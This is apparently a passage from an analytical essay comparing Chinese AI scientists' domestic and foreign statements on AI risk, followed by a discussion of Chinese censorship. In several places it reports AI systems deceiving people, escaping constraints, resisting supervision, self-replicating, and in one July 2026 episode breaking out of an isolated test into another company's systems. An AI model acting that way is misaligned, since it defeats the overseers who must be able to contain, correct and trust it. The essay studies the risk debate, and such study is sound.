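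### Xue Lan

Xue spoke in Washington, and then to People's Daily about three months later, at the end of July 2026. He chairs the National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, so his words have some official weight in both places.

In the interview, which Pekingnology translated, Xue divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and the wider effects of AI on society. He called loss of control the most concerning and said that both it and misuse had "already begun to emerge". Societies used to have decades to adjust to new technology, he said, but it could now arrive like a tsunami. He insisted that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems.

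He then told the interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause. Yang asked if a pause could work. Xue didn't answer, but described a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become, and said that this stage "must be avoided". That is the substance of the first Beijing red line, which he signed in 2024, although he did not call it a red line or mention signing it.

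Judging only by his own words on the two occasions, Xue gave a sterner warning at home than in Washington. He did not mention loss of control or extinction in any of his answers to Sanders. This was partly because Sanders asked him about diplomacy and Chinese regulation, and asked Zeng how AI could escape human control.

Only the signatories' comments about China change with the audience. Xue told the Americans that China was trying to balance innovation and safety, and that its rules still had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He said this was because regulators move more slowly than technology, so they have to act quickly, accept some holes and repair them later. In People's Daily he described this speed as a strength that no other country could match, and he praised President Xi's foresight. He mentioned no weaknesses there, although he said that governance everywhere tends to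 lag behind.

He also speaks differently about the United States. On Capitol Hill he called the idea of a US–China race inaccurate and proposed that the two countries cooperate on safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He told People's Daily that he would not comment further on the United States, but that there was little reason to expect more from it at present. This criticism is mild, and he was firmer about AI companies, saying that society could not let them push it along without having a say in where they were heading.

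Xue spent much more of his interview on development than Zeng did. He talked about what AI could do for poorer countries and what Chinese companies could earn by helping them. He also explained China's relative optimism by saying that Europeans and Americans remember how painful the earlier industrial revolutions were, whereas China received those technologies when they were already mature. This implies that the Chinese public is calm partly because it lacks that experience, which is hardly reassuring.

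Zeng told Sanders, in front of Xue, that Xue supports the October 2025 statement. If he does, then in People's Daily he presented a weaker version of his own position as something other people were asking about. But he may regard a halt to superintelligence and a pause on today's best models as separate questions, so it is easy to read too much into his silence about his own support.

An older pair of statements, both involving Xue, looks more like the pattern that foreign observers expect. Two weeks after signing the Beijing statement in March 2024, with its warning of existential risk, he spoke at the China Development Forum about the difficulties of governing AI. The China Development Research Foundation's record shows him listing an administrator's concerns: rules change more slowly than technology; companies don't know what worries the government most and the government doesn't know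 what the technology might do, which he called "common ignorance"; misusing AI takes few resources and preventing misuse takes many; and no single country, company or international organisation can solve the problem alone. According to Yicai, he also wanted global governance to protect technological development from geopolitics. His emphasis in the speech certainly differed from the statement's, but whatever his audience, it also differs from that of most computer scientists. In Washington two years later, he again cited slow regulation and geopolitics, telling Americans that these were reasons why international efforts had achieved so little.

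That May, Xue's school, Tsinghua SPPM, posted a full Chinese translation of an article on catastrophic AI risk that he had written with Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" had appeared in the American journal *Science* a week earlier. Its abstract lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the dangers, as the introduction on the school's site shows. A public policy school's web page has a small audience, but the school publicized the article openly and advertised Xue's part in the headline, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

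His institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, was equally open about the Capitol Hill event, at least in English. Its *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) describes the event as a joint warning about potential existential risks.

### Zhang Ya-Qin

Of the five signatories, Zhang is the most likely to warn foreigners while reassuring his compatriots. He led a large technology company, his institute works with industry, and most of what he publishes in Chinese is about the prospects for AI. In June 2023, four months before the Oxford meeting, he spoke on generative AI at the Summer Davos forum in Tianjin. His institute, Tsinghua AIR, headlined its report "Give entrepreneurs, researchers and companies more confidence in the AI era" (*2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤:AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心*, 2023).

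But Zhang may also have made the strongest statement in this comparison. In an undated Chinese text on the Tsinghua AIR website, evidently written in 2024 after the Beijing meeting, he described three kinds of risk. The first is false information, such as imitations of Biden and Trump. The second arises when AI extends into machines and living things, where a model that goes out of control or falls into the wrong hands could do great harm. The third is existential risk (生存风险), and he wrote that large models could bring dangers comparable to nuclear weapons and pandemics. He thought there was still time to change course if people first recognised the danger.

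Like the Oxford statement, Zhang proposed compulsory registration, red lines and immediate shutdown. He also attacked an opinion he had heard among technologists, that they should build the models first and let the government regulate afterwards. He wrote that it might be too late by then. He mentioned both IDAIS meetings by name and told readers that the Beijing participants had called joint action the key to preventing existential risk for humanity.

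Zhang also made a sales pitch in the same document. He estimated that the industrial opportunity was at least 100 times that of the personal computer, and he expected robots to outnumber people within ten years. He thought that in fifty or a hundred years a new form of life might combine silicon and carbon and make people into something like "supermen". He listed this under breakthroughs, though some of his fellow signatories would list it under risks.

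He asks for less spending in his Chinese texts than in the ones he signed. He proposed 10 percent at the China Development Forum and again in this text, and "10 percent or more" in his June 2024 article. Because the figure appears three times, it looks like his considered view of what Chinese companies, foundations and institutes should spend, rather than a slip or a translator's error. It is lower than the third that IDAIS demanded, but he does not deny the reason for that demand.

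The June article, "Some views on the development of AI", is more cautious than the undated text. The first three of its four main parts cover technical trends, the road to AGI and driverless cars. In the last, on governance, Zhang put ethics and values above technology and asked for red lines to prevent "catastrophic" risks. He did not use the term "existential risk". He quoted the first two Beijing red lines, on self-replication or self-improvement and on power-seeking, but replaced those on weapons, cyberattacks and deception with an ellipsis. The two he kept concern AI systems escaping control, while those he omitted concern deception and more familiar matters of state security, so the cut does not look like an attempt to turn loss of control into a security topic.

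By late 2025 the balance had moved further towards growth. In *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize AI's great opportunity"), an editorial for the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, Zhang Ya-Qin (2025) predicted that the world would soon have eight to ten companies making leading general-purpose models, three or four of them Chinese. One of the editorial's five sections is about risk. In it he wrote that the risk of misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields had risen from low to medium, and that models increasingly deceive people, escape their constraints and resist human supervision, above all when developers release new versions. He expected the spread of AI agents, systems that pursue goals on their own, to multiply the dangers. He blamed no company or country, and said only that geopolitics was holding back cooperation while the world's capacity to deal with the risks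 grew weaker.

The editorial is best compared with the IDAIS statement from Shanghai, which Zhang had signed that July. In the editorial, he repeats the statement's warning about deception and calls for global cooperation in general terms, but leaves out its demands for safety assurance and verifiable red lines. He signed the editorial himself, so a reporter's cuts cannot explain the omission. The editorial also doesn't mention extinction, but that is weaker evidence, because the IDAIS participants had already stopped using the word "existential" by their Venice text a year earlier.

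Tsinghua AIR posted its Chinese report on the London meeting in May 2026, five weeks after the event. Its staff wrote an introduction to precede the full translation of the statement. Although the statement is mostly about hackers and pathogens, they ended their summary with the possibility that increasingly autonomous systems might go out of control, which takes up only part of one sentence in the statement. The London participants also wrote that capable agents make both cyber and biological dangers worse, while the neighbouring item in the institute's news list is about a forum that revealed the "unlimited possibilities" of AI agents.

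The institute's Chinese-language news covers both the promise and the dangers of AI, as does the London text for foreign readers. The participants warned that one serious disaster could destroy public trust and waste the benefits of AI, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. For Zhang, who wants the industry to grow, that argument for safety works with Chinese and foreign audiences alike.

### Andrew Yao

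Yao's own remarks to Chinese audiences are short. In June 2023 he discussed AI safety with Stuart Russell at a conference in Beijing. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports the exchange, but its English text is partly a machine-generated summary, so it is poor evidence for exact wording.

Yao said there that people needed to solve their own problems before they could think about controlling AI. He thought there was still time to build a system of governance, but only until someone created AGI or an arms race began. He was wary of the machines' owners, who might want to change other people's behaviour and could hide that intention inside a complicated program. Russell told the Beijing audience that humans might lose control of their future as gorillas had lost control of theirs. Yao was again milder than Russell in the Oxford press release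 four months later, whose readers were mostly foreign.

Two years later, Yao sounded more alarmed. In June 2025 he warned that large models "will deceive people" once they become intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". MIRI quotes both phrases from a report in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, so the Chinese term translated as "existential" is uncertain. Sanders later cited the warning on Capitol Hill when he asked Zeng whether people who give such warnings were exaggerating.

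A month later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao gave a more guarded interview to Jin of the financial outlet Yicai. He attributed the worry about control to "several experts", whereas in June he himself had predicted deception. He did complain directly that theoretical guarantees were missing, which is a serious complaint from a theorist of computation. He added that nobody could predict how deeply AI would change society, but that people everywhere could live better if safety governance was done well. He also praised Shanghai as a promising centre for such governance, with the right timing, location and people.

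Yao blamed nobody in the interview and asked for no red lines or slowdown. Readers learned about human control over AI from a paragraph Jin added about the IDAIS statement, which Yao signed that same week. As far as the reports show, he made both the June and July remarks at home, so a difference between home and abroad cannot explain the change. The change looks more like the difference between a warning and a conference interview. Interviewers also choose the questions, and one about what Shanghai could contribute would have been enough to prompt the second half of his answers.

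### Fu Ying

Fu's pair of sources offers the weakest comparison, because her listeners were foreign in every case. In February 2025 she spoke on a panel with Yoshua Bengio at a forum alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Her centre at Tsinghua published accounts in both languages, so we can compare only what each set of readers learned, not what she told Chinese and foreign listeners.

The Chinese account is Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) ("Fu Ying on AI safety and governance during the Paris AI Action Summit"). In it, Fu says Chinese concern about AI has two levels, and begins with the risks of applying the technology. She points out that the government had already asked for safe and controllable AI in its 2017 development plan, and that AI is now widely used in the economy, finance, medicine and city management. She also explains that China formed a network of institutions,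 CnAISDA, rather than a single AI safety institute as other countries had, because many ministries, institutions and companies were working on the subject and a network let all of them take part.

Xinhua's English report of the trip, *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), includes a much starker warning from Fu that AI has the potential to "beat humankind" if countries face it separately. The report then turns to American efforts to blockade Chinese technology. The warning thus supports the state news agency's complaint to foreign readers that cooperation is the only protection and the United States is obstructing it.

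Fu (2025) makes the same argument in her South China Morning Post article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, writing that "some countries" were trying to shut down platforms for collaboration just when the world needed them. When her centre reposted the article, the staff added a Chinese introduction that presents China's experience as "Chinese wisdom" and calls for each side to respect the other's core interests. The English summary, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), also opens with her call to rise above geopolitical interference. Chinese and English readers got nearly the same message about who was to blame.

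Fu had signed two IDAIS statements with Bengio by then, but they argued in public. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* describes their exchange as testy. She still signed a third statement that July.

Her position has changed over a longer period. In November 2019 she opened a speech in Beijing by saying everyone knew that superintelligence was still very far away. She was already asking whether China and the United States would protect the world from technological danger together or use technology to hurt each other. She still asks that question, but now describes the danger as more serious.

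### The pairs side by side

None of the five denies at home what they signed abroad. Zhang comes closest, with his 10 percent figure and his remark in March 2024 that the risk was still manageable, but he also told Chinese readers that models could threaten human survival. Zeng's "slow down a little" is weaker than "stop", though someone who wants to stop superintelligence would presumably accept a slower pace as a first step.

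The Chinese term for "loss of control", 失控, is ambiguous, which complicates recording who names that risk. Researchers at Fu's centre wrote in a 2025 glossary of AI risk terms that Chinese literature had no definition of it for AI. In ordinary use it can mean that a machine stops working as its rules require, or that people can no longer direct it. The IDAIS participants fear only the second. Zeng clearly means the second, because he ties the word to a failure of alignment, and so does Xue, who ties it to AI that improves itself without engineers. Zhang's phrase about a model that goes out of control or falls into the wrong hands could mean either, but his list of red lines strongly suggests the second.

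In the table, "changed emphasis" means the speaker makes the same basic point with different weight, and "silence" means the speaker leaves out, for Chinese audiences, something they told foreign audiences or signed. Zhang has two rows because his record changes between 2024 and 2025. Fu's result is provisional because she was not addressing a Chinese audience.

| Person and pair | Loss of control or extinction | Red lines or slowdown | Development | Blame | Result |
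|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng: People's Daily, January 2026, and Capitol Hill, April 2026 | Loss of control in both; his own answers do not mention extinction in either | "Slow down a little" at home; "stop superintelligence" in Washington | Very little, apart from the formula | Mainly developed countries at home; companies in Washington | No difference on the danger; changed emphasis on the remedy; silence about his support for the 2025 statement |
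| Xue: People's Daily, July 2026, and Capitol Hill, April 2026 | Loss of control named only at home; extinction in neither | Reports others' talk of a pause; says that AI improving itself without people must be avoided | A large part of the interview | Companies and, mildly, the United States at home; geopolitics in Washington | Changed emphasis, with the stronger warning at home |
| Zhang: Chinese texts of 2024, and the Oxford and Beijing statements | Both, in the undated text | Registration, red lines and shutdown | Most of each text | Technologists who want to build first and regulate later | No difference on the danger; changed emphasis on spending |
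| Zhang: editorial of 2025, and the Shanghai statement | Deception and resistance to supervision; no extinction | None | Four sections of five | Geopolitics, with no country named | No difference on deception; silence on the remedies |
| Yao: remarks of June and July 2025, and the Shanghai statement | "Existential risks" in June; loss of control as other experts' view in July | None reported | Little, apart from praise for Shanghai | Nobody | Changed emphasis; silence on red lines |
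| Fu: Chinese and English accounts of Paris, February 2025 | AI could "beat humankind", in Xinhua's English report | None reported | Wide use of AI in China, in the Chinese account | The United States and geopolitics | Changed emphasis (provisional) |

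## The view that the gap is small

In June 2025, Thomas Mahnken told Congress he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks" of AI (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). Representative Johnson had asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, whether attention to safety could make the United States lose the race. Clark said he saw no trade-off so far, and compared AI to cars, which people buy because they have airbags and seat belts. Mahnken did see a trade-off, and his greater worry was that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong while the Chinese had no such discussion. He gave no evidence for this, Johnson did not ask for any, and Mahnken's next sentence was about the danger of attacks on data centres.

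Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, said that relations between the US and China in AI would shape the world's political order for decades. If only one side worries about safety, its caution looks like a handicap. In Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, the reporter stated the suspicion more strongly, introducing it by writing that China "likely has no such fears".

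The signatories' own statements in Chinese show that Mahnken's claim, taken literally, is false. Some people who follow the Chinese debate go further and think that scientists say much the same at home as abroad, and that foreigners miss the domestic statements because they can't read Chinese. Logogram makes the fullest case for this view, and calls the assumption that China has no conversation about AI risk "quite silly". According to Logogram, Chinese researchers have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom, and many younger ones follow the arguments on X.

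The essay's best argument is that Chinese scientists talk about danger mostly to a Chinese audience. Most of its sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many of the speeches were never promoted in English. If the scientists talked about danger only to convince foreigners that China was being careful, they would want foreigners to hear them. The author argues that even a planned deception would have mainly affected Chinese public opinion.

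The author does not take every statement at face value. Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines in public, and some repeat a message they have been told to promote. But they can speak fairly freely on subjects where the leadership has not settled its policy. The author also suspects that some experts talk about AI safety mainly to join a global class of far-sighted technologists, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it. The length and detail of a scientist's record are therefore a rough guide to how seriously to take their statements.

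### Four scientists at home

Huang Tiejun has the longest record. In 2015 he published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one, whether by physically copying the brain or simulating it, and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them. His reasons included that machines could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves repeatedly. He welcomed the prospect, hoping that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity could merge into its evolution, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". The article shows an early interest in superintelligence but can hardly be called a warning.

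In February 2015 a more alarming account, a Chinese translation of an American blogger's essay on superintelligence, spread widely on WeChat. Wang Weilian (2015), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in Chinese with *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), subtitled with the question of whether the theory is science or junk. He complained about far-fetched conjectures and hand-drawn charts that cited no real data. So the fear of superintelligence and an expert's dismissal of it were both circulating in Chinese ten years before Mahnken spoke.

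A 2021 paper by Huang and six co-authors is much closer to a warning. They trace the dangers of AGI to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and what they call the "uncontrollability of consciousness". They propose understanding the systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how developers design, train and secure them. Logogram finds that this roughly matches earlier Western lists of safety problems, but also finds the paper meandering and perhaps confused. In one place "consciousness" seems to mean the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples, which the researchers want to build, but in another it is the quality that lets a machine evade human control. They recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and say that only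 a simulation of the whole human brain would work.

Since then Huang has often spoken about the risks. He distinguishes sudden dangers that everyone notices at once, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, such as pollution by chemical fertilisers. He counts the flood of low-quality text from language models among the slow ones. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and much faster, and asked what would then be left for people to do.

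He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram considers this implausible, since the company had released several other major models in the meantime. But in the same interview he said that the right response to danger was to speed up defences without slowing AI down, arguing that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He never withdrew his support for the pause, so his position in Chinese combines a demand he shares with Western campaigners and an argument that many AI companies would gladly accept. He has also said that spending on risks should match the enthusiasm for development, but doubted that it would.

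Zhou Bowen took up safety later, but in more technical detail. At the World AI Conference in 2024 he presented the "AI-45° Law". On a graph of capability against safety, progress should follow a 45-degree line, so that every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. The rule is hard to apply because the angle depends on the scale of each axis, and safety and capability have no common unit. It also allows capability to grow at any speed as long as safety keeps up, which fits well with the development-and-security formula. A year later Huo Fupeng, an official of the state planning agency, cited it as a leading example of Chinese thinking about the most advanced AI, according to Concordia AI.

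The paper that proposes the law also sorts safety methods into three layers. The first makes a system roughly follow human wishes, the second lets people intervene in how it works, and the third has the system reflect on its own behaviour and values. Logogram doubts this sorting because the paper puts training a model to forget dangerous knowledge in the first layer and training it on human feedback in the second, although both often adjust a model in similar ways to stop unwanted behaviour. The paper also lists some research goals, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, alongside existing methods.

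In 2025 Zhou tied safety requirements to a five-level scale of AGI. A system at the fourth level, better than 99 percent of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on itself as it evolves. His laboratory and Concordia AI also published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early warning signs for self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Concordia's newsletter therefore partly covers the organization's own work. Zhou's warnings differ in form from those of IDAIS because he gives engineers dangers to test for and rarely predicts a catastrophe.

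Zhang Bo has been warning for longer than Zhou, and more bluntly. In a speech at the 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen, before the release of ChatGPT, he said scientists had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, not predicting that AI will take power. At the time he dismissed the idea that people might use AI to create weapons, later the subject of an IDAIS red line, and worried more about fraud with faked images and voices.

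On other occasions Zhang has plainly meant the larger danger. He has said that if machines become more intelligent than people, "we will lose control over them", and that such machines should be restricted and regulated. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which Logogram thinks he means something like long-term goals and the ability to plan for them. He thinks there is a trade-off between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent and so cannot obey completely. He doubts that systems can be both highly capable and fully controllable, which is what many safety researchers hope to achieve.

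Zheng Nanning is the most surprising of the four, because Concordia found that he had not spoken publicly on the dangers of advanced AI before July 2025. His speech in the main forum of the World AI Conference was about systems that understand goals and make plans, and one slide dealt with safety. He said AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that once it took charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. He was speaking a month after the hearing, and this last point is close to a direct answer to Mahnken's fear of going too slowly.

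Zheng's record is thin by Logogram's own test, since it consists of one slide. The slide matters because he had briefed the Politburo three months earlier, although Concordia does not report what he told its members about risk. His audience was also partly foreign, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spoke in the same forum.

Of these four, only Huang signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, but the other three all warned in China about AI beyond human control. This is the opposite of what one would expect if scientists saved their strongest words for foreigners.

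### Two texts from one week in April 2026

On 13 April 2026, four days before the London meeting of IDAIS began, sixteen Chinese scientific societies issued a joint initiative on AI governance. The societies, which include the national associations for computing, automation and AI, belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body that organised the drafting. Because it is a joint text, the initiative is a better guide to mainstream Chinese science than any one person's speech, but it is also more cautious.

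The *Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance* (2026) calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It separates "immediate risks", such as disinformation and privacy leaks, from "potential systemic risks", such as loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape. The London participants mentioned loss of control only near the end of their statement and did not mention self-replication or escape. The Chinese societies were more specific than the international group about the dangers that foreigners most often suppose Chinese scientists avoid at home.

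| | Scientific societies, 13 April | IDAIS, London, 17–19 April |
|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human control | Loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape, as potential risks | Loss of control, as one of the wider risks ahead |
| Misuse | Disinformation, privacy leaks, abuse of algorithms, manipulation of models | Cyberattacks on infrastructure; design of dangerous pathogens |
| Timing | None given | Some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year |
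| Duties of developers | Ethical review of research; lawful and secure data | Testing before release, possible delay, access controls |
| International action | A UN body, mutual recognition of standards, help for developing countries | A shared commitment to prevention, led especially by the United States and China |
| Politics | Against "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles" | No comparable complaint |

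The two groups differ most in what they want done. The London participants proposed legal duties that could delay a company's product. The societies asked for systems of risk assessment, early warning and joint prevention, without saying what should trigger them or who should be able to stop a developer. A Chinese company could endorse the whole initiative without changing its plans. The societies did not mention extinction or catastrophe. They wanted scientists to guide the public towards an accurate understanding of AI's progress and potential risks, which could mean warning people or reassuring them.

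The initiative also followed a political dispute. In late March, the umbrella body and several scientific groups had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference, whose organisers had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) mentions the dispute and quotes the first half of the sentence against hegemony, but leaves out loss of control, self-replication and escape. Jiang's China Daily report, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (2026), includes all three.

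This complicates the claim that foreigners miss such warnings because they do not read Chinese. The societies published a complete English version themselves. An English reader who relied on Xinhua would have missed the warning because an editor left it out, but a China Daily reader would have seen it. Translation may also have hidden the warning, since the official English version puts loss of control under the heading "Upholding Security and Preventing Risks", where an American searching for a Chinese debate about AI *safety* might not look.

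### Who hears the warnings

Logogram believes these scientists are among the most prominent and authoritative voices available to ordinary Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI. That may well be true, but the author gives no audience figures, and much of the essay's evidence consists of academic papers and conference speeches. Few people without technical training would finish a 2021 journal article on the security risks of AGI. Zeng Yi's interview in People's Daily is better evidence that a warning reached readers outside the field.

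There are some other signs of a wider audience. In September 2024 the business magazine Fortune China (2024) reported on the IDAIS statement from Venice under the headline *人工智能可能很快失控* ("AI may soon go out of control") and quoted its sentence about catastrophic consequences for all humanity. A national association of youth science educators reposted the societies' initiative in full. Its editors wrote an introduction about ethics and the use of AI in education, but did not mention machines escaping control.

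In July 2026 a loss of control at an American company brought the subject into the general news. OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *人工智能安全风险凸显* ("AI safety risks come to the fore"), a report on a Beijing forum for the state-run China News Service (Zhao, Liu and Kong 2026), opened with the episode. Zeng told the forum that his team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and found that current models displayed fewer than 30 of them, so many dangers had yet to appear. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, listed more familiar problems, including industrial accidents, failures of public infrastructure and growing inequality.

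Official documents have also made the idea of losing control of AI more familiar. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου* ("Artificial intelligence out of control"), traces it to a safety framework that China published in September 2024. The framework said that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In September 2026, a day after a third version came out, a foreign ministry spokesman called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). These official statements are weak evidence of what any scientist believes, but they mean that a scientist who raises loss of control in China is using a term the government also uses.

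### Who was counted

Logogram chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang partly because they were among the most vocal on safety and had received less Western coverage than some others. A few clear examples are enough to answer someone who says there is no conversation about safety, but they can't show how common such views are among the thousands of Chinese AI researchers who have never given a speech on the subject.

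The same limit applies to Wasil and Durgin's earlier comparison of the two countries, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). They collected public statements by experts and officials. For China, they searched for the term for AGI and then for related terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They included only statements that acknowledged serious dangers, favoured people likely to advise the government, and did not claim to be systematic. They concluded that experts in both countries worried about AGI, about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, and about systems that escape control. But they made a much smaller claim about existential risk, attributing concern about it in China to "some influential minority" of scholars.

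Some of the quotations they found are striking. Scientists in Peking University's computer science department wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". In 2020 Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of China's internet firewall, imagined AI systems that harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Zhang Ya-Qin suggested in 2023 that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium, and said every technology was like nuclear technology in this respect. Yet three of the seven Chinese quotations about danger come from a single technical standard for generative AI. In one, the drafters told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but the other two are about illegal or "unhealthy" content and violations of socialist values. A list like this proves that the warnings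 exist but gives little idea of how much of the discussion they take up.

Logogram finds that the scientists' arguments are sometimes fuzzy, and suggests that they have not been tested in much hostile debate. A reader who commented on the essay called the thinking "narrow and shallow" for such senior people, then checked an online map of scientific research and found only eight clusters of AI safety work in which Chinese papers made up more than a tenth of the total. That was a quick search by one reader, but it fits Logogram's complaint. The fuzziness makes it harder to say that Chinese and foreign audiences hear the same message, because a sentence about machine "consciousness" may or may not be a warning about control. But it also counts against the idea that the scientists are performing for foreigners, since someone who wanted to impress them would probably have borrowed their vocabulary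 more carefully.

Mahnken could defend a narrower version of his suspicion. Two of Wasil and Durgin's American quotations come from Senate testimony, in which Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly described the dangers to lawmakers. None of their Chinese quotations comes from a similar setting. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Zheng's briefing to the Politburo, which was private.

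## The explanation from censorship and self-censorship

Some of what the signatories publish at home is milder than what they sign. Zhang Ya-Qin's editorial of late 2025 left out the verifiable red lines he had endorsed that July. Zeng Yi explained the statement against superintelligence in People's Daily without mentioning that he supports it. Foreign observers tend to attribute such omissions to censorship.

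One version of this explanation is that officials or editors remove warnings that scientists wanted to give, so a lecture or an institute's website should be blunter than a newspaper. The other is that scientists leave the warnings out themselves because they fear the consequences, in which case a lecture should be about as mild as a newspaper. Neither version easily explains Zeng's interview, in which he gave one of the strongest warnings on record in the party's own newspaper.

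### Between the scientist and the reader

A professor in Beijing might think that every company, including Chinese ones, should stop training larger models until someone can show that people will stay in control of them. That opinion could become weaker at five points before it reaches the public.

The professor may trim the warning first by dropping "including the Chinese ones", which leaves most of it intact. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, describes this kind of caution among the founders of Chinese technology companies in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026). They saw Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappear from public view after he criticised financial regulators, and they now avoid grand statements about what AI is for. Scientists who sit on government committees have different things to lose, but they also saw what happened to Ma.

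Next, an outlet decides whom to invite, which can change the coverage without anyone altering a word. In September 2026 the standards body TC260 released the third version of China's national framework on AI risks. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on") quoted three people. Two worked for institutions that had helped write the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release. The third came from an industry alliance. They talked about contaminated training data, testing and the sharing of incident reports. None mentioned people losing control of AI, although one of the framework's five principles is about preventing it.

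CCTV's discussion programme News 1+1 chose a law scholar, Wen Yuheng. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), he explained that AI agents can now do harm online that spills over into the physical world. Viewers therefore heard about the framework from people whose job is to make rules work. But a document about regulation naturally attracts regulators and lawyers, and nothing suggests that anyone kept a computer scientist off the programme.

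Third, propaganda offices tell outlets which subjects to promote, which to avoid and which to cover only in official wording. They seldom publish these instructions, so outsiders can rarely tell whether one lies behind a particular omission. Editors who take their questions from the leader have less need to be told which ones are forbidden. This kind of encouragement is easier to see than a ban because the same phrases appear in different texts. The first sentence of TC260's preface repeats, word for word, part of a speech Xi Jinping had given two months earlier. In that speech Xi also asked how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and the People's Daily used his question as the headline of its article about students who hand their thinking over to AI.

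Editors also cut what scientists say. Song's 2025 report omitted Yao's point about control, but we can't know whether it was cut for political reasons or just for length. China Daily's editors made a similar cut to their interview with Zeng, but they can't have done so to protect the Chinese public, because their readers were foreigners.

Finally, a regulator or a platform may delete the text after publication. The government makes internet companies responsible for most of the deletion and can fine them or shut them down if they fail, so they have good reason to delete more than they were asked to. Deletion is also the easiest step to study in bulk, because researchers can copy the text during the few hours it is online.

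### What censors removed in 2011

The best-known attempt to do so is by King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They tested two ideas about what censors try to remove. One was that censors delete criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies. The other was that they delete talk that could help people act together outside the government's control, whether or not it is critical.

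In the first half of 2011, the researchers' automated system copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, then checked repeatedly which ones had disappeared. The researchers chose 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game. From about 3.7 million posts, they drew a random sample of 127,283 for closer analysis. Censors had removed about 13 percent of all posts. The rate was 24 percent for the topics the researchers had expected to be most sensitive, and 16 or 17 percent for the rest.

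They then looked for bursts, short periods when the number of posts on a topic jumped far above its usual level, and found 87. They sorted the event behind each burst into one of five groups: collective action, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. Two people who knew Chinese politics sorted the events separately and agreed on 86 of them. For each burst, the researchers compared the percentage of posts that censors removed during the burst with the percentage removed on the same topic at other times. On average, the percentage was 27 points higher during bursts about events that could lead to collective action, 1 point lower during bursts about policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news. When an event could lead to collective action, censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it.

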